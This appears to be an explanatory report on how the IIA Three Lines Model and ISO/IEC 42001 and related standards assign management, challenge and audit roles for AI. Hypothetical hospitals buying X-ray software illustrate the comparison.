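# Management, oversight and assurance roles in AI standards and audit guidance, and their fit with frontier developers

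## What are the three lines, and which documents assign them for AI?

Organizations that build or use artificial intelligence (AI) must decide who directs the work, who is accountable for its risks, who questions those people, and who checks the whole arrangement from outside it. Standards bodies, government agencies, auditors' associations and legislators have published documents that assign some of these roles for AI. The documents differ in wording and legal weight, and a shared vocabulary makes them easier to compare. A widely used one is the Three Lines Model from the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the international professional association for people who audit organizations from the inside.

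### How the model works

The IIA set out the modern version in a 2020 position paper. The governing body, which in most companies is the board of directors, is at the top. It answers to stakeholders such as owners, customers, employees and regulators, decides how much risk the organization will accept, and gives management money and authority.

Management holds the first two lines. The first line is the managers and teams who make and deliver the product or service and are responsible for its risks. The second line is specialists, such as compliance officers or risk managers, who advise, monitor and challenge the first line. Internal audit is the third line. It examines how well everyone else manages risk, and it reports to management and the governing body.

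Suppose a chain of bakeries sells bread that it labels nut-free. The bakers and shop managers are the first line because they keep the ingredients apart and label the loaves. A food-safety manager is the second line, and advises on allergens, swabs the counters and tells shop managers when the cleaning is not good enough. An internal auditor is the third line, and visits the shops once a year, compares what people do with the written procedure, assesses whether the swabs would catch a problem, and reports to the board. If a customer falls ill, the food-safety manager may have given poor advice, but the people running the shop were still responsible for managing the risk. The IIA holds that the first line keeps this responsibility however many specialists advise it.

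The reporting lines matter as much as the jobs. Shop managers report to the chief executive, who reports to the board. The food-safety manager would normally report to the chief executive as well, although the IIA accepts a direct reporting line from the head of a second-line function to the board, and some financial regulators require one. Even then, in the IIA's view, the second line is "never fully independent from management, regardless of reporting lines". Its advice and objections are part of how management makes decisions.

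The head of internal audit, whom the IIA calls the chief audit executive, reports primarily to the board, though a senior executive may handle administrative matters. The board hires and fires this person, approves the audit plan and its budget, and meets with them without managers present.

If the bakery's board asked its auditor to run the allergen programme as well, the next year she would be auditing her own procedure, her own swabbing schedule and her own judgment that the schedule was good enough. Even if she were honest, she would probably still overlook whatever she overlooked the first time, and the board could not tell whether a clean report meant that there were no problems or that she had missed them. So the IIA wants internal auditors to stay out of management decisions and to decline to give assurance on anything they run or have recently run. The board then has to get that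 assurance from someone else.

Auditors are independent in this sense if they answer to the governing body, have free access to the people and data they need, and can plan and carry out their work without interference. The IIA still expects them to talk to managers regularly, so that they understand the business well enough to audit the right things.

The IIA defines assurance as a statement meant to raise stakeholders' confidence in governance, risk management and controls. The auditor reaches it by comparing what she finds with established criteria. For example, she gives assurance when she reports that the shops follow the allergen procedure and that the procedure meets the food-safety rules. An internal auditor may also give advice, such as suggesting that the shops bake the nut-free loaves first each morning, but the manager decides whether to follow it. If nobody had worked out what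 counts as adequate separation of nuts and flour, the auditor could not give assurance about it and could report only what she saw and what she thought of it.

Outsiders such as external auditors also give assurance. They may do so because a law requires it or because the board wants a second opinion.

The IIA warns that the lines are roles, not departments, and that their numbers do not imply a sequence. The owner of a bakery with four employees, for example, might fill two roles by baking the bread and setting the allergen policy.

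### From lines of defense to a statement for boards

The idea predates the IIA's version. Protecht's *The Three Lines in 2026* (2026), an article by the head of risk research at a risk-software vendor, traces it to British finance, where the regulator noted in 2003 that many firms had adopted "three lines of defence". European federations of risk managers and internal auditors drew it as a diagram in 2010. The IIA published its own paper in January 2013, and that version became dominant because of the association's international reach. In 2015 the Basel Committee, which sets standards for bank supervision, used the three lines in its governance principles for banks.

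In the 2013 paper, management control was the first line of defense, the functions that oversee risk and compliance were the second, and independent assurance was the third. Its examples of second-line functions were financial control, security, risk management, quality, inspection and compliance. In *Is Risk Management a 2nd Line Function in the Updated Three Lines*, Norman Marks recalls that when he asked the IIA leaders involved what the model was for, they told him they meant it to explain internal audit and its relations with everyone else, not to serve as a governance framework for organizations to adopt. Some organizations say they adopted it as a governance framework anyway.

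Critics said the model was rigid, reinforced silos, and emphasized defense when companies also have to take risks to succeed, according to Corporate Compliance Insights' *IIA Sets Exposure Period for Proposed Updates to Three Lines of Defense*. In July 2020 the IIA (2020) removed the word "defense" from the name, reasoning that decisions about risk are as much about seizing opportunities as about defensive moves. It also grouped the first and second lines together under management and rewrote the text as a set of principles. In September 2024 it lightly revised the paper to match the glossary of its new professional standards.

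The current version, dated July 8, 2026, is one of the IIA's Statements of Position, which are official statements of its Global Board of Directors' views. *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model* (Mims, 2026) gives the full title as *Assurance and Advice in Support of Effective Governance: Three Lines Model*, which fairly reflects the document's emphasis. Mims, writing for an accounting firm, finds the core structure intact, and Protecht's article also reports no material difference from 2020. Management still owns the risks, specialists still support and challenge management, and internal audit still gives independent assurance without taking on management's responsibilities.

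The IIA mostly changed the model's audience and emphasis. It now names the board as the primary audience and presents the model as a way to help directors and executives decide how to arrange oversight.

It also discusses the difference between assurance and advice more fully. Mims summarizes assurance as evaluating whether governance and controls are adequate and effective, and advice as pointing out emerging issues and possible improvements. The 2024 edition of the 2020 paper already defined both terms.

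The IIA also gives more space to coordination. It wants the three lines to share plans and information, and to rely on one another's work where sensible, so that the board receives one coherent picture instead of three partial ones. It calls the developed form of this integrated assurance. *The Case for Integrated Assurance* (2026), an issue of the IIA's newsletter for directors, Tone at the Top, cites a survey of nearly 2,000 risk, audit and compliance professionals by the publisher Wolters Kluwer. Some 60% of organizations had not started or were at an early stage, and only 9% of respondents reported a mature effort.

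The remaining change of emphasis concerns chief audit executives who take on second-line work, such as running the risk-management function. The IIA reaffirms that the organization must then have safeguards to protect internal audit's independence. According to Protecht's article, the recommended safeguards are clearly defined roles, separation of advisory and assurance work, and openness about conflicts of interest. A companion statement, published the same day, goes further and accepts that a chief audit executive may, with safeguards, supervise other functions that provide assurance. The article suggests that an uncharitable reader could see the two statements as expanding internal audit's permitted territory into the work of risk managers. The article was written by a risk manager and the IIA speaks for internal auditors, so neither is a neutral judge of the boundary. These safeguards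 are weaker than the bakery rule, under which the auditor never runs the allergen programme.

The Society for Corporate Governance, an association of company lawyers and board secretaries, objected to parts of the draft in its *Comment Letter on IIA Stakeholder Review Draft* (2026). One passage had boards determine the level and combination of assurance the organization needs, which the Society thought could draw directors into designing assurance when their job is to oversee it. It warned that an internal audit function with second-line duties risks reviewing its own work. It also feared that people would treat a conceptual model as a benchmark, making companies with different but well-tested structures look deficient.

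The final text partly answers the letter's point about structure, whether or not the IIA had the letter in mind. In the wording Tone at the Top quotes, integrated assurance is "not a structural requirement", and its design should reflect the organization's own context and risks. The IIA relies on the safeguards to address self-review, and their effectiveness will depend on each board's willingness to enforce them.

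Marks worries instead that the second line now includes almost anybody. Information-security teams and finance departments both run controls, like the first line, and advise other teams on theirs, like the second. He credits the 2026 revision with describing second-line staff as people who provide expertise, support, monitoring and challenge, whereas he says earlier versions had them overseeing the first line. But the 2020 paper, at least in its 2024 edition, already used nearly the same words. The IIA would presumably reply to his main complaint that lines are roles, and one team can hold two. That is consistent, but it concedes a good deal to Marks. If half the departments in a company sit in both lines, a director learns little from hearing that a function is "second line", and has to ask what its staff do and whose decisions they can change.

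Banks have used the three lines for longer than almost anyone, yet they keep having failures of risk management, which led GARP (2024), the association of financial risk professionals, to ask whether the model works. These failures show that an organization can assign every role in the model and still manage risk badly, but not that the model caused the failures or that banks without it would have done better.

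### What force the documents have

The importance of assigned roles depends on what happens to an organization that ignores them. The documents on AI fall into roughly six kinds.

A certifiable standard is a set of requirements that an outside firm, called a certification body, can audit a company against. The main example is ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI within an organization. Adoption is voluntary unless a customer or regulator requires it, but a company must meet the requirements to be certified. The certification body decides whether to issue the certificate and can later withdraw it.

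The AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is voluntary and carries no certificate. An organization can adopt as much or as little of it as it likes.

The Three Lines Model and the IIA's separate framework for auditing AI are professional guidance, meant for members of a profession. The IIA also issues professional standards with firmer language. Under one of them, chief audit executives "must coordinate" with other providers of assurance. But these standards are written for auditors, not for the companies that build AI, and the IIA acknowledges that not every organization has to have internal audit. A company can therefore lawfully have no third line unless some other rule requires one.

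Public auditors' criteria are what a supreme audit institution, a country's independent public auditor, uses to assess government bodies. The US Government Accountability Office has published such criteria for AI. An agency that falls short can expect a critical public report, and legislators may act on it, but the auditor cannot order the agency to change.

A code of practice can fall between advice and law. Developers choose whether to sign the European Union's code for general-purpose AI, but the EU's AI Act imposes duties on them either way. Those that sign can use the code to show that they meet these duties, and the rest have to show it some other way. The Act is a statute, the last of the six kinds. It binds every organization within its scope, and regulators can fine those that break it.

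Some parts of a document can also be more binding than others. In ISO's drafting rules, "shall" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation and "may" a permission, so a role that appears only in a "should" sentence is recommended rather than required, even in a certifiable standard. A voluntary framework can also become binding later, when a customer writes it into a supplier's contract. The Society for Corporate Governance's fear about benchmarks is that voluntary frameworks could become binding informally, without a contract.

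### Whom the documents address, and five questions to ask of them

Two kinds of organization recur in these documents, deployers and frontier developers. A deployer uses an AI system in its own activities, usually one that someone else built, as a hospital does when it buys software to sort X-rays. A frontier developer trains general-purpose AI models at or near the highest current level of capability, as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind do. A company can be both, for example if a frontier developer also uses AI to screen job applicants. A deployer such as the hospital can ask its supplier for evidence and decline to buy, but a frontier developer has no supplier for the model it is training, and much of the evidence about what that model can do has to come from its own staff.

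Five questions bring out what each document does about roles, for either sort of organization:

1. Who sets direction, including how much risk is acceptable?
2. Who owns the risk, in the sense of having to manage it and answer for it?
3. Who challenges the owners? Bank supervisors speak of "effective challenge", which is critical questioning by people with the knowledge, independence and standing to change a decision. A junior analyst whose memo nobody has to read does not provide it.
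4. Who gives assurance, and to whom? An auditor who reports only to the executive in charge of the work gives the board very little.
5. Who can stop the work?

Under the Three Lines Model, the answers to the first four questions are the governing body, the first line, the second line, and internal audit reporting to the governing body. The fifth question, who can stop the work, is harder. Second-line staff support, monitor and challenge, but those duties do not include a veto. Internal auditors may not take management decisions, such as closing a kitchen. So by default, the power to stop work stays with the managers who run it and the board above them, unless the organization deliberately gives it to someone else. The bakery can write into its rules that the food-safety manager may shut a shop on the spot. Without such a rule, she can tell everyone there are nuts in the flour but cannot stop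 the bread from going on sale.

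## Whom does ISO/IEC 42001 make responsible for AI?

ISO/IEC 42001 makes top management responsible for AI. Top management is ISO's term for the person or group that directs and controls an organization at the highest level. It must assign two specific responsibilities to people it chooses. The organization decides most other questions about roles itself, including whether anyone has the job of challenging the managers who run the AI.

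The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published the standard in December 2023 as *Information technology* (2023). The Bureau of Indian Standards reissued the same text in India as *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024), and SIST did so in Slovenia as *Information technology* (2026), so the 2023 wording is still in use.

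ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and processes through which an organization directs its AI work. It does not set performance thresholds for the AI itself, such as the number of fractures that a hospital's X-ray sorting software may miss. The hospital has to set its own criteria for acceptable risk, assess the software against them and keep records of the results.

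### Requirements, controls and guidance

Clauses 4 to 10 contain the requirements, which cover, in order, the organization's situation, leadership, planning, support, operation, performance evaluation and improvement. ISO uses the same clause numbers and much of the same wording in its standards on other subjects, such as quality and information security, so a company already certified to one of those standards will find the AI standard familiar. The leadership passages are therefore largely a template, and most of their sentences would still make sense if they were about information security.

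Annex A lists 38 controls, which are measures for managing risk, such as keeping event logs or recording where data came from. Annex B gives advice on carrying out each one. Two other annexes offer background on objectives, sources of risk and use of the standard in different sectors.

In practice, a control in Annex A binds an organization only once it has decided that it needs that control. Every control contains the word "shall", but organizations need not use all of them, according to the annex's opening text. ISO labels Annex B "normative", which means that it forms part of the requirements, but the advice itself uses "should". An organization has to consider the advice on the controls it needs, but it does not have to explain why if it then does something else.

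Under clause 6.1.3, an organization that has assessed its risks decides how to treat them and which controls the treatment needs. It checks these controls against Annex A to make sure it has not missed any necessary ones, and adds its own where Annex A falls short. It then writes a statement of applicability, which contains the necessary controls and justifies what the organization has included and excluded. The organization can justify excluding a control on the grounds that the risk assessment did not show a need for it, or that no outside rule requires it. It can exclude a control altogether or only for particular AI systems.

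Davies, in *ISO standard offers AI Management System template*, makes the same distinction for privacy professionals: organizations that want a certificate must follow the clauses but can leave out controls if they justify the omission. He also calls the standard "light on detail", which is a fair description of how it treats roles.

An organization that excludes a control must still meet any clause that imposes the same duty. A hospital that excluded control A.3.2, on AI roles, would gain very little, because clause 5.3 separately requires top management to assign relevant roles. But if it excluded control A.3.3, on reporting concerns, the standard would no longer require it to have a reporting process, because no clause contains that requirement.

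### The organization's own role

Clause 4.1 requires an organization to consider the intended purpose of the AI systems it develops, provides or uses, and to determine its role in relation to them. "Role" here means the organization's place among everyone involved with a system, from the company that builds it to the people it affects, rather than anyone's job title.

A note to the clause lists six kinds of role. The same six appear in ISO's vocabulary standard for AI, ISO/IEC 22989, published as ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2022):

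- AI providers, which offer products or services that use AI systems, in the paraphrase given by HITRUST's *AI Personas*, a guide to a security certification. They include companies that run platforms for others to build on.
- AI producers, such as developers, designers and testers.
- AI customers, including users.
- AI partners, such as firms that integrate systems or supply data.
- AI subjects, including the people whose data a system processes.
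- Relevant authorities, including policymakers and regulators.

An organization can have several of these roles at once. The hospital is a customer of the company that makes its X-ray software, and its patients are subjects. If the hospital starts retraining the software on its own scans, it also becomes a producer. It might reasonably have excluded the controls on development and training data before, but excluding them then becomes hard to justify. According to the note, an organization's roles can determine which requirements and controls apply to it, and to what extent.

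The list is much less useful for deciding who should check whom. Under producers, the note names developers and designers, but also testers and evaluators, impact assessors, and "AI governance and oversight professionals". Grouping the people who build a system with the people who judge it is fine in a list of who takes part in AI, but a manager cannot use it to identify the second line. The note also lists "deployers" under producers, although a deployer in the usual sense, such as the hospital, fits more naturally under customers.

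### What top management must do

Clause 5.1 gives top management eight duties. It must ensure that the organization has an AI policy and objectives that fit its strategy, that the standard's requirements become part of ordinary business processes, that the necessary resources are available, and that the management system achieves its intended results. It must also explain why this matters, direct and support the people who contribute, promote continual improvement, and help other managers lead in their own areas.

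The first four of these are duties to "ensure" something, so top management can delegate the work as long as it makes sure the work gets done. A note adds that a responsible culture can be an important demonstration of leadership, but notes do not contain requirements, so an organization cannot fail an audit for not following one.

Clause 5.2 requires top management to establish the AI policy. The policy must suit the organization's purpose, provide a framework for setting objectives, and include commitments to meet applicable requirements and to keep improving the management system. The organization must document it and communicate it to staff. Annex B suggests that the policy should reflect how much risk the organization is willing to take, and that management should approve a role responsible for developing and reviewing it. The hospital could follow this advice by naming its medical director.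 It could instead have the chief executive's office revise the policy on no fixed schedule, as long as the hospital had considered the advice and the policy still met the clause.

Who counts as top management depends on the scope of the management system. Clause 4.3 lets the organization set that scope, taking account of its situation and of what interested parties require. If the system covers only part of the organization, ISO/IEC defines top management as whoever runs that part. For example, if a hospital limited its system to the radiology department, the head of radiology would be top management and would have the duties in clause 5. The hospital's chief executive might have no duties under the standard. Anyone who relies on a certificate therefore needs to read its scope to judge how senior the responsible people are.

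Clause 5.3 is the main provision on roles, and it is short. Top management must ensure that the organization assigns and communicates the responsibilities and authorities for relevant roles. It must also assign responsibility and authority for two particular tasks:

1. ensuring that the AI management system conforms to the standard;
2. reporting to top management on how the system performs.

Both tasks concern the management system. The person assigned the first would check, for example, that the hospital has a policy, carries out risk assessments on schedule and keeps the required records. The second task is a little less clear, because ISO/IEC defines "performance" to cover either the results of using AI or the results of the management system, depending on context. In clause 5.3 the context points to the management system. A report could therefore show that the radiology department completed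 every risk assessment on time and contain very little about missed fractures. Clause 5.3 would not require the hospital to report both, although a sensible hospital would.

The clause does not require the two tasks to go to different people, or to anyone outside the team that runs the AI, and it does not give the person who reports access to the board. Clause 7.2 does require people whose work affects the organization's AI performance to be competent on the basis of suitable education, training or experience. Effective challenge also takes independence and standing, but ISO/IEC 42001 lets the organization decide whether the people in these two jobs have them.

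Clause 6.1.3 comes closest to assigning a risk owner. It requires the organization to get approval from "the designated management" for its plan to treat AI risks and for accepting whatever risk remains. This is a real improvement over a company where nobody in management has to accept the remaining risk. However, the standard does not specify how senior these managers must be or whether they may approve risks that their own department created.

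### Roles and concerns in Annex A

Under control A.3.2, the organization defines and allocates roles and responsibilities for AI according to its needs. The guidance on this control, in B.3.2, lists twelve areas that can require an assigned role. In the Bureau of Indian Standards' text, these are development, performance, data quality, human oversight, supplier relations, asset and resource management, safety, security, privacy, risk management, impact assessments, and showing that the organization can consistently meet legal requirements.

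An organization that named someone for each item on the list would cover a good deal. But the list doesn't distinguish management's first-line work, such as development, from its second-line work, which typically includes risk management and privacy. One person could be responsible for all twelve items. The list also omits independent review and the power to stop a project, although an organization could add them.

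Elsewhere, Annex B does refer indirectly to the power to stop. Its advice on development suggests release criteria, as well as approvals and sign-offs at various stages. Its advice on deployment suggests conditions that a system has to meet before release, which can include management approval. Whoever withholds a sign-off can hold up a release, but the organization decides who that is, and it might be the project's own manager. The advice on responsible use mentions human reviewers with authority to override an AI system's decisions. This authority would let a radiologist override the software's reading of one X-ray, but not switch the software off for the whole hospital.

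Control A.3.3 comes closer to giving someone the means to challenge. It has the organization set up a process for reporting concerns about its role with respect to an AI system, at any point in the system's life. The advice on the control is unusually specific. The process should:

- offer confidentiality, anonymity or both;
- be open to contractors as well as employees;
- have qualified staff with powers to investigate and resolve what they hear;
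- let them escalate matters to management quickly;
- protect both reporters and investigators from reprisals;
- produce a response within a suitable time.

An organization can use an existing channel, such as a whistleblowing line. Suppose a radiographer at the hospital notices that the software does badly on patients with metal implants, and her manager tells her not to worry. Under this kind of process, she could report the problem without going through him, and someone with the power to investigate would have to look into it.

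This is still different from a second line, because nothing happens until somebody complains. A risk manager should be looking for the implant problem before any radiographer notices it. Concerns also go up to management, and the advice does not mention the board. The protections that make the process worth having, such as the safeguards against reprisals, are all in the advice, so an organization could adopt the control, consider the advice and build something weaker. A separate control, A.8.3, gives users and other outside parties a way to report harm.

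### Suppliers and customers

The stated aim of the controls in A.10 is for the organization to understand its responsibilities and remain accountable when third parties are involved at any stage. The organization is to ensure that responsibilities are divided among itself, its partners, suppliers, customers and other third parties (A.10.2). It is also to have a process for checking that what it buys fits its approach to responsible AI (A.10.3), and to take account of what its customers expect and need (A.10.4).

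Under Annex B's advice, the hospital would first document everyone involved with the X-ray software and what each is responsible for. That might include the company that built the model, another that supplied training scans, a contractor that installed the software, and the hospital itself. The supplier should deliver adequate documentation. If the software does not perform as intended, or affects people in ways that do not fit the hospital's approach, the hospital should require the supplier to correct it.

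A supplier can also treat a risk by telling its customer about it, so that the customer can deal with it. If the software is valid only for adults, the supplier should make that limit clear so that the hospital can avoid using it on children's scans. This division of labour is sensible when the customer can act on the warning, but it works less well when the warning is deep in a long manual and the supplier considers the risk dealt with.

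An organization can exclude A.10.2 if it gives a justification, and this could remove its duty to divide responsibilities explicitly with its suppliers. When something goes wrong, the organization and the supplier may then find that each had assumed the other was responsible. Even with the exclusion, Clause 8.1 requires the organization to control externally provided processes, products and services that are relevant to the management system.

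### Two hospitals that could both conform

Suppose two hospitals buy the same X-ray software and each sets up an AI management system for the whole hospital. Their role charts might look like this:

| Task | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Establishes the AI policy (5.2) | Chief executive and her team | Chief executive and his team |
| Ensures that the management system conforms (5.3) | Head of AI risk, who has no part in running the software | Radiology operations manager, who runs the software |
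| Reports on the system's performance (5.3) | Head of AI risk | Radiology operations manager |
| Accepts the remaining risk (6.1.3) | Medical director, after a written opinion from the head of AI risk | Head of radiology |
| Assesses the impact on patients (6.1.4) | Patient-safety team | Radiology operations manager |
| Handles staff concerns about AI (A.3.3) | Compliance office | Nobody; the hospital excludes the control and gives a justification |
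| Can suspend the software | Head of AI risk, under a hospital rule | Head of radiology |

Hospital A has a challenge function. Its head of AI risk works outside radiology, gives an opinion before anyone accepts a risk, and can suspend the software. At Hospital B, the manager who runs the software also assesses its effects, checks that the management system conforms, and reports on performance. His boss accepts the risk. Even if the manager does all of this well, nobody in the chart is assigned to challenge his judgments.

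Both charts could conform to the role provisions. Each hospital's top management has established a policy and assigned the two responsibilities in clause 5.3, and a designated manager accepts the remaining risk. Hospital B's weakest point is its exclusion of A.3.3, because an outside auditor could question whether the risk assessment supports it. The hospital could resolve this by pointing staff to an existing complaints line, but it would still have no challenge function.

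An auditor could also object to Hospital B's chart under control A.3.2, which calls for roles that suit the organization's needs. If the hospital's own risk assessment had identified the operations manager's conflict of interest, a chart that did nothing about it would be hard to defend. This objection depends on the hospital having recorded the conflict, and the person assessing the risks may well be the operations manager. Both hospitals must also arrange internal audits, which have their own impartiality rules.

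ISO/IEC wrote the standard for organizations of any size or type and, according to the introduction, deliberately left out specific guidance on management processes. This flexibility is reasonable for a clinic with two doctors, which cannot employ a third to challenge their decisions. It is much harder to defend for a hospital with 5,000 employees, but no clause requires the hospital to separate the jobs that the clinic has to combine.

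### Where the board comes in

Neither chart mentions a board, and the standard does not require them to. ISO/IEC 42001 defines a governing body as the people accountable for the organization's performance and conformance, such as a board of directors or trustees, but the requirements in clauses 4 to 10 give it no duties. Top management sets the policy, makes the assignments under clause 5.3, receives the reports and periodically reviews the whole system. The definition allows for the governing body and top management to be the same people, as they may be in a small organization. In a large one, the trustees could know that the hospital holds a certificate but never learn what the reports contained.

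In its advice on policies, Annex B suggests that the governing body's policies should inform the AI policy. It then refers readers to another standard, ISO/IEC 38507.

ISO/IEC (2022) published ISO/IEC 38507, guidance for members of governing bodies, more than a year before ISO/IEC 42001. The committees on AI and on IT governance prepared it together. It covers the "use of AI", which it defines to include developing a system, so it addresses the boards of companies that build AI as well as companies that buy it.

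Its central point is that the governing body remains accountable for everything the organization does, including decisions made through AI, and that "this accountability cannot be delegated". Directors should take responsibility for the use of AI instead of attributing it to the system. If the X-ray software misses a tumour, for example, the hospital's trustees cannot blame the software. The guidance warns that directors can face penalties, removal from office or legal action if their inadequate care or oversight lets problems arise.

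Under the guidance, the board should direct the use of AI, and management should choose particular systems in line with that direction. The board should learn enough about AI to give that direction, and should treat the intended use of AI as part of the organization's risk appetite, the amount and type of risk it is willing to take. Before management picks a product, the hospital's trustees might decide that software may put X-rays in order of urgency but may not send a patient home without a doctor looking at the image.

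ISO/IEC groups the practices a board may need to strengthen under four headings. Direction covers policy, strategy, resources and codes of ethics. Oversight includes monitoring and getting assurance that the organization has carried out the board's decisions. Evaluation means judging threats, opportunities, results and the board's own methods of governance. Reporting means showing stakeholders that the people accountable for AI are governing it effectively. A board can improve its members' AI skills, review the organization's use of AI more often, make sure someone represents staff concerns, and set up or strengthen subcommittees for strategy, risk, audit or ethics.

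ISO/IEC 38507, which is written for directors, fills much of the gap that ISO/IEC 42001 leaves above top management, but only for organizations that choose to read it. ISO/IEC 42001 refers to it in notes and in Annex B. The only other standard that ISO/IEC 42001 makes part of its requirements is the vocabulary, ISO/IEC 22989. A company can therefore be certified under ISO/IEC 42001 even if its directors have never read ISO/IEC 38507.

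Because risks can change quickly, ISO/IEC advises organizations to show willingness to modify or abort projects if necessary, but it does not specify who should make that decision. The trustees of Hospital B could follow this advice and still have nobody except the head of radiology who can switch the software off.

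## Does ISO/IEC 42001 require an independent third line?

ISO/IEC 42001 requires internal audits, but an organization can meet that requirement without a third line. At Hospital B, the radiology operations manager runs the X-ray software and also reports on how well the hospital manages it, so someone else would have to audit his work. The auditor could be a colleague from finance with a few days to spare, and the trustees might never see the audit report.

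### How an organization checks its own system

Clauses 9 and 10 set up a cycle in which the organization measures, audits, reviews and corrects its AI management system.

Under clause 9.1, the organization decides what to monitor and measure, how and when to do so, and evaluates the results. ISO/IEC 42001 defines monitoring as determining the status of something, and measurement as determining a value (ISO, 2023). Hospital B might monitor whether radiologists still check the software's readings, and measure how many fractures the software misses. The clause does not require anyone independent to do this, so the operations manager can do all of it.

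Clause 9.2 requires internal audits at planned intervals to check whether the management system meets the standard and the organization's own rules. ISMS.online, a compliance-software company, points out that auditors must check whether the system works in practice, not only whether the policies exist. The organization must also define the criteria and scope of each audit, keep records, and set up an audit programme that covers frequency, methods and responsibilities.

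Clause 9.3 requires top management to review the whole system at planned intervals, considering the audit findings and monitoring results, among other things, and to decide what to change.

Clause 10 requires continual improvement and covers how to respond to a nonconformity, which is a failure to fulfil a requirement. A corrective action removes the cause of a nonconformity so that it does not happen again. Suppose the auditor finds that Hospital B installed a software update without assessing the risks. Doing the missing assessment would fix only that case. The corrective action might be a rule that the IT department installs no update until it has the risk assessment. A missed fracture is a nonconformity only if it breaks a requirement, such as a limit on errors that the hospital has set for itself.

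### Who may audit, and who gets the report

Clause 9.2 requires the organization to select auditors and conduct audits in a way that ensures objectivity and impartiality. Sprinto, another compliance-software company, takes this to mean that auditors cannot audit activities they are directly responsible for. That rules out the operations manager. A radiographer who works for him would also be a poor choice, because she would be judging her own boss.

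The audit results go to "relevant management". Bright Defense's *ISO 42001 Internal Audit Guide for 2026* interprets this as the managers responsible for the audited areas. On that reading, a report on the operations manager's work could go to the operations manager and the head of radiology. Top management would learn of the results through its review under clause 9.3, but neither clause requires anyone to report them to the trustees. If the management system covered only the radiology department, the audit and review could both be completed without anyone outside the department receiving a report.

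The third line in the Three Lines Model differs from this in several ways:

| | Internal audit under clause 9.2 | Third line |
|---|---|---|
| Permanence | Audits at planned intervals; no standing function | A standing function with its own plan and budget |
| Recipient of results | Relevant managers, and top management through its review | The governing body, as well as management |
| Remit | The AI management system, within its scope | Governance, risk management and controls across the organization |
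| Appointment of the auditor | The organization decides | The board hires and dismisses the head of audit |

A part-time auditor can satisfy clause 9.2. The finance colleague could take a two-day course, such as BSI's *ISO/IEC 42001 Artificial Intelligence Management System Internal Auditor*, and then spend a week each year on the audit. Clause 7.2 requires her to be competent, and she could not audit her own work.

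An outsourced auditor can also satisfy the clause. A note to ISO's definition of "audit" allows an external party to conduct an internal audit on the organization's behalf, so the hospital could hire a consultant for the week. If the head of radiology chose the consultant, paid the invoice and received the report, the arrangement could still be impartial enough for the clause, but the consultant would have an obvious reason to soften the findings.

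An auditor's remit matters as much as the reporting line. An auditor working under clause 9.2 would check whether a designated manager had accepted the remaining risk from the X-ray software. If the head of radiology had signed the form, the hospital would conform. A third-line auditor could question whether the head of radiology should be the one to sign, given that the software saves his department money, and raise this with the trustees.

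Defenders of the standard can answer some of this criticism well. Under ISO's drafting rules, a management standard should suit organizations "of every size" (ISO, 2021), and requiring an internal audit department would exclude a clinic with two doctors. ISO's draft revision of its auditing guidance, ISO 19011, likewise covers audits by large teams and by one person working alone (ISO, 2025). A hospital that has an internal audit department can still give it the clause 9.2 audits and have it report to the trustees.

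The reply is right about departments, but the IIA also treats the third line as a role, not a department. Clause 9.2 does not require a reporting line to the board. ISO could have limited such a requirement to organizations with a separate board, which would have placed no burden on the clinic.

*Harmonized structure for MSS with guidance for use*, a 2023 draft that ISO has since withdrawn, reproduces the template behind ISO's management standards, with advice for the committees that write them. It advises committees to include requirements for the governing role where someone other than top management governs the organization. It cites ISO 37001, the anti-bribery standard, as a case where the writers had to separate that role from top management. ISO/IEC 42001 contains no requirements for a separate governing role.

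### Certification from outside

An organization that wants a certificate also needs an audit by a certification body. ISO/IEC 17021-1 (ISO, 2015) sets the general rules for these bodies, and ISO/IEC 42006 (ISO, 2025) adds rules for those that audit AI management systems.

The scope statement and the statement of applicability largely determine what the outside auditors look at. The scope statement sets the boundaries of the management system, such as the departments, activities and AI systems it covers. The statement of applicability records which controls the organization has chosen and why, and it must reflect all the risks the organization has identified.

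The certificate must identify the version of the statement of applicability it is based on. A customer who reads only the certificate will therefore know that the statement exists, but not which controls the organization left out. The standard requires the organization to make its necessary controls available to interested parties "as appropriate", which gives the organization considerable discretion over who sees them.

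Certification runs in three-year cycles, which IAS (2021), an organization that accredits certification bodies, describes in its training slides:

1. The initial audit has two stages. The first is mainly about documents and readiness, and the second is about whether the organization does what the documents describe. The certification body then decides whether to issue the certificate, and the cycle starts on the date of that decision.
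2. Surveillance audits follow in the first and second years. According to Amtivo, a certification body, the auditor checks earlier nonconformities, the effectiveness of the system and any new activities.
3. A recertification audit takes place in the third year, before the certificate expires. Amtivo describes it as similar in detail and intensity to the second stage of the initial audit.

Auditors grade a nonconformity as major if it affects the management system's ability to achieve its intended results, and as minor otherwise. If Hospital B had forgotten to record the date of one risk assessment, that would probably be minor, but never having assessed the software's impact on patients would probably be major. Several minor nonconformities about the same requirement can together count as a major one, because they may point to a systemic failure.

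This outside check is a form of assurance, but it does not make the certification body the organization's third line. The certification body audits one management system against one standard, within the scope the organization has set. The organization also pays for the audit, and ISO acknowledges in ISO/IEC 17021-1 that this is a potential threat to impartiality.

### What ISO/IEC 42006 demands of certification bodies

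ISO published ISO/IEC 42006 in July 2025, about a year and a half after ISO/IEC 42001. Its rules on independence are stricter than those in clause 9.2 of ISO/IEC 42001. A certification body must not provide consulting to its ISO/IEC 42001 clients on management systems for AI, information security, data protection or risk management. It must not carry out their internal audits either, even if it calls them "inspections" or "assessments". It may teach public courses if it sticks to generic information. During an audit, it may point out where a client could improve, as long as it does not recommend a specific solution.

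These rules deal well with self-review, but they do less about the auditor's dependence on the client's fee, since a client that dislikes a strict auditor can look for another when the contract ends.

The requirements for auditors are quite detailed. Each auditor needs:

- an education or professional training equivalent to university level;
- at least four years of full-time work in information technology or data protection, and at least one year related to AI systems;
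- at least 24 hours of training that includes audits of AI management systems;
- experience of at least ten audit days or three management-system audits in the past five years.

The people who review audit reports must meet the same criteria. The audit team as a whole must understand machine learning and other AI techniques, and know every control in Annex A and how organizations implement it. It must also be able to trace signs of an incident that seriously harmed people back to the part of the management system that failed. For example, if the hospital's software had missed fractures in children, the team should be able to determine whether the cause was the purchasing checks, the risk assessment or the staff training.

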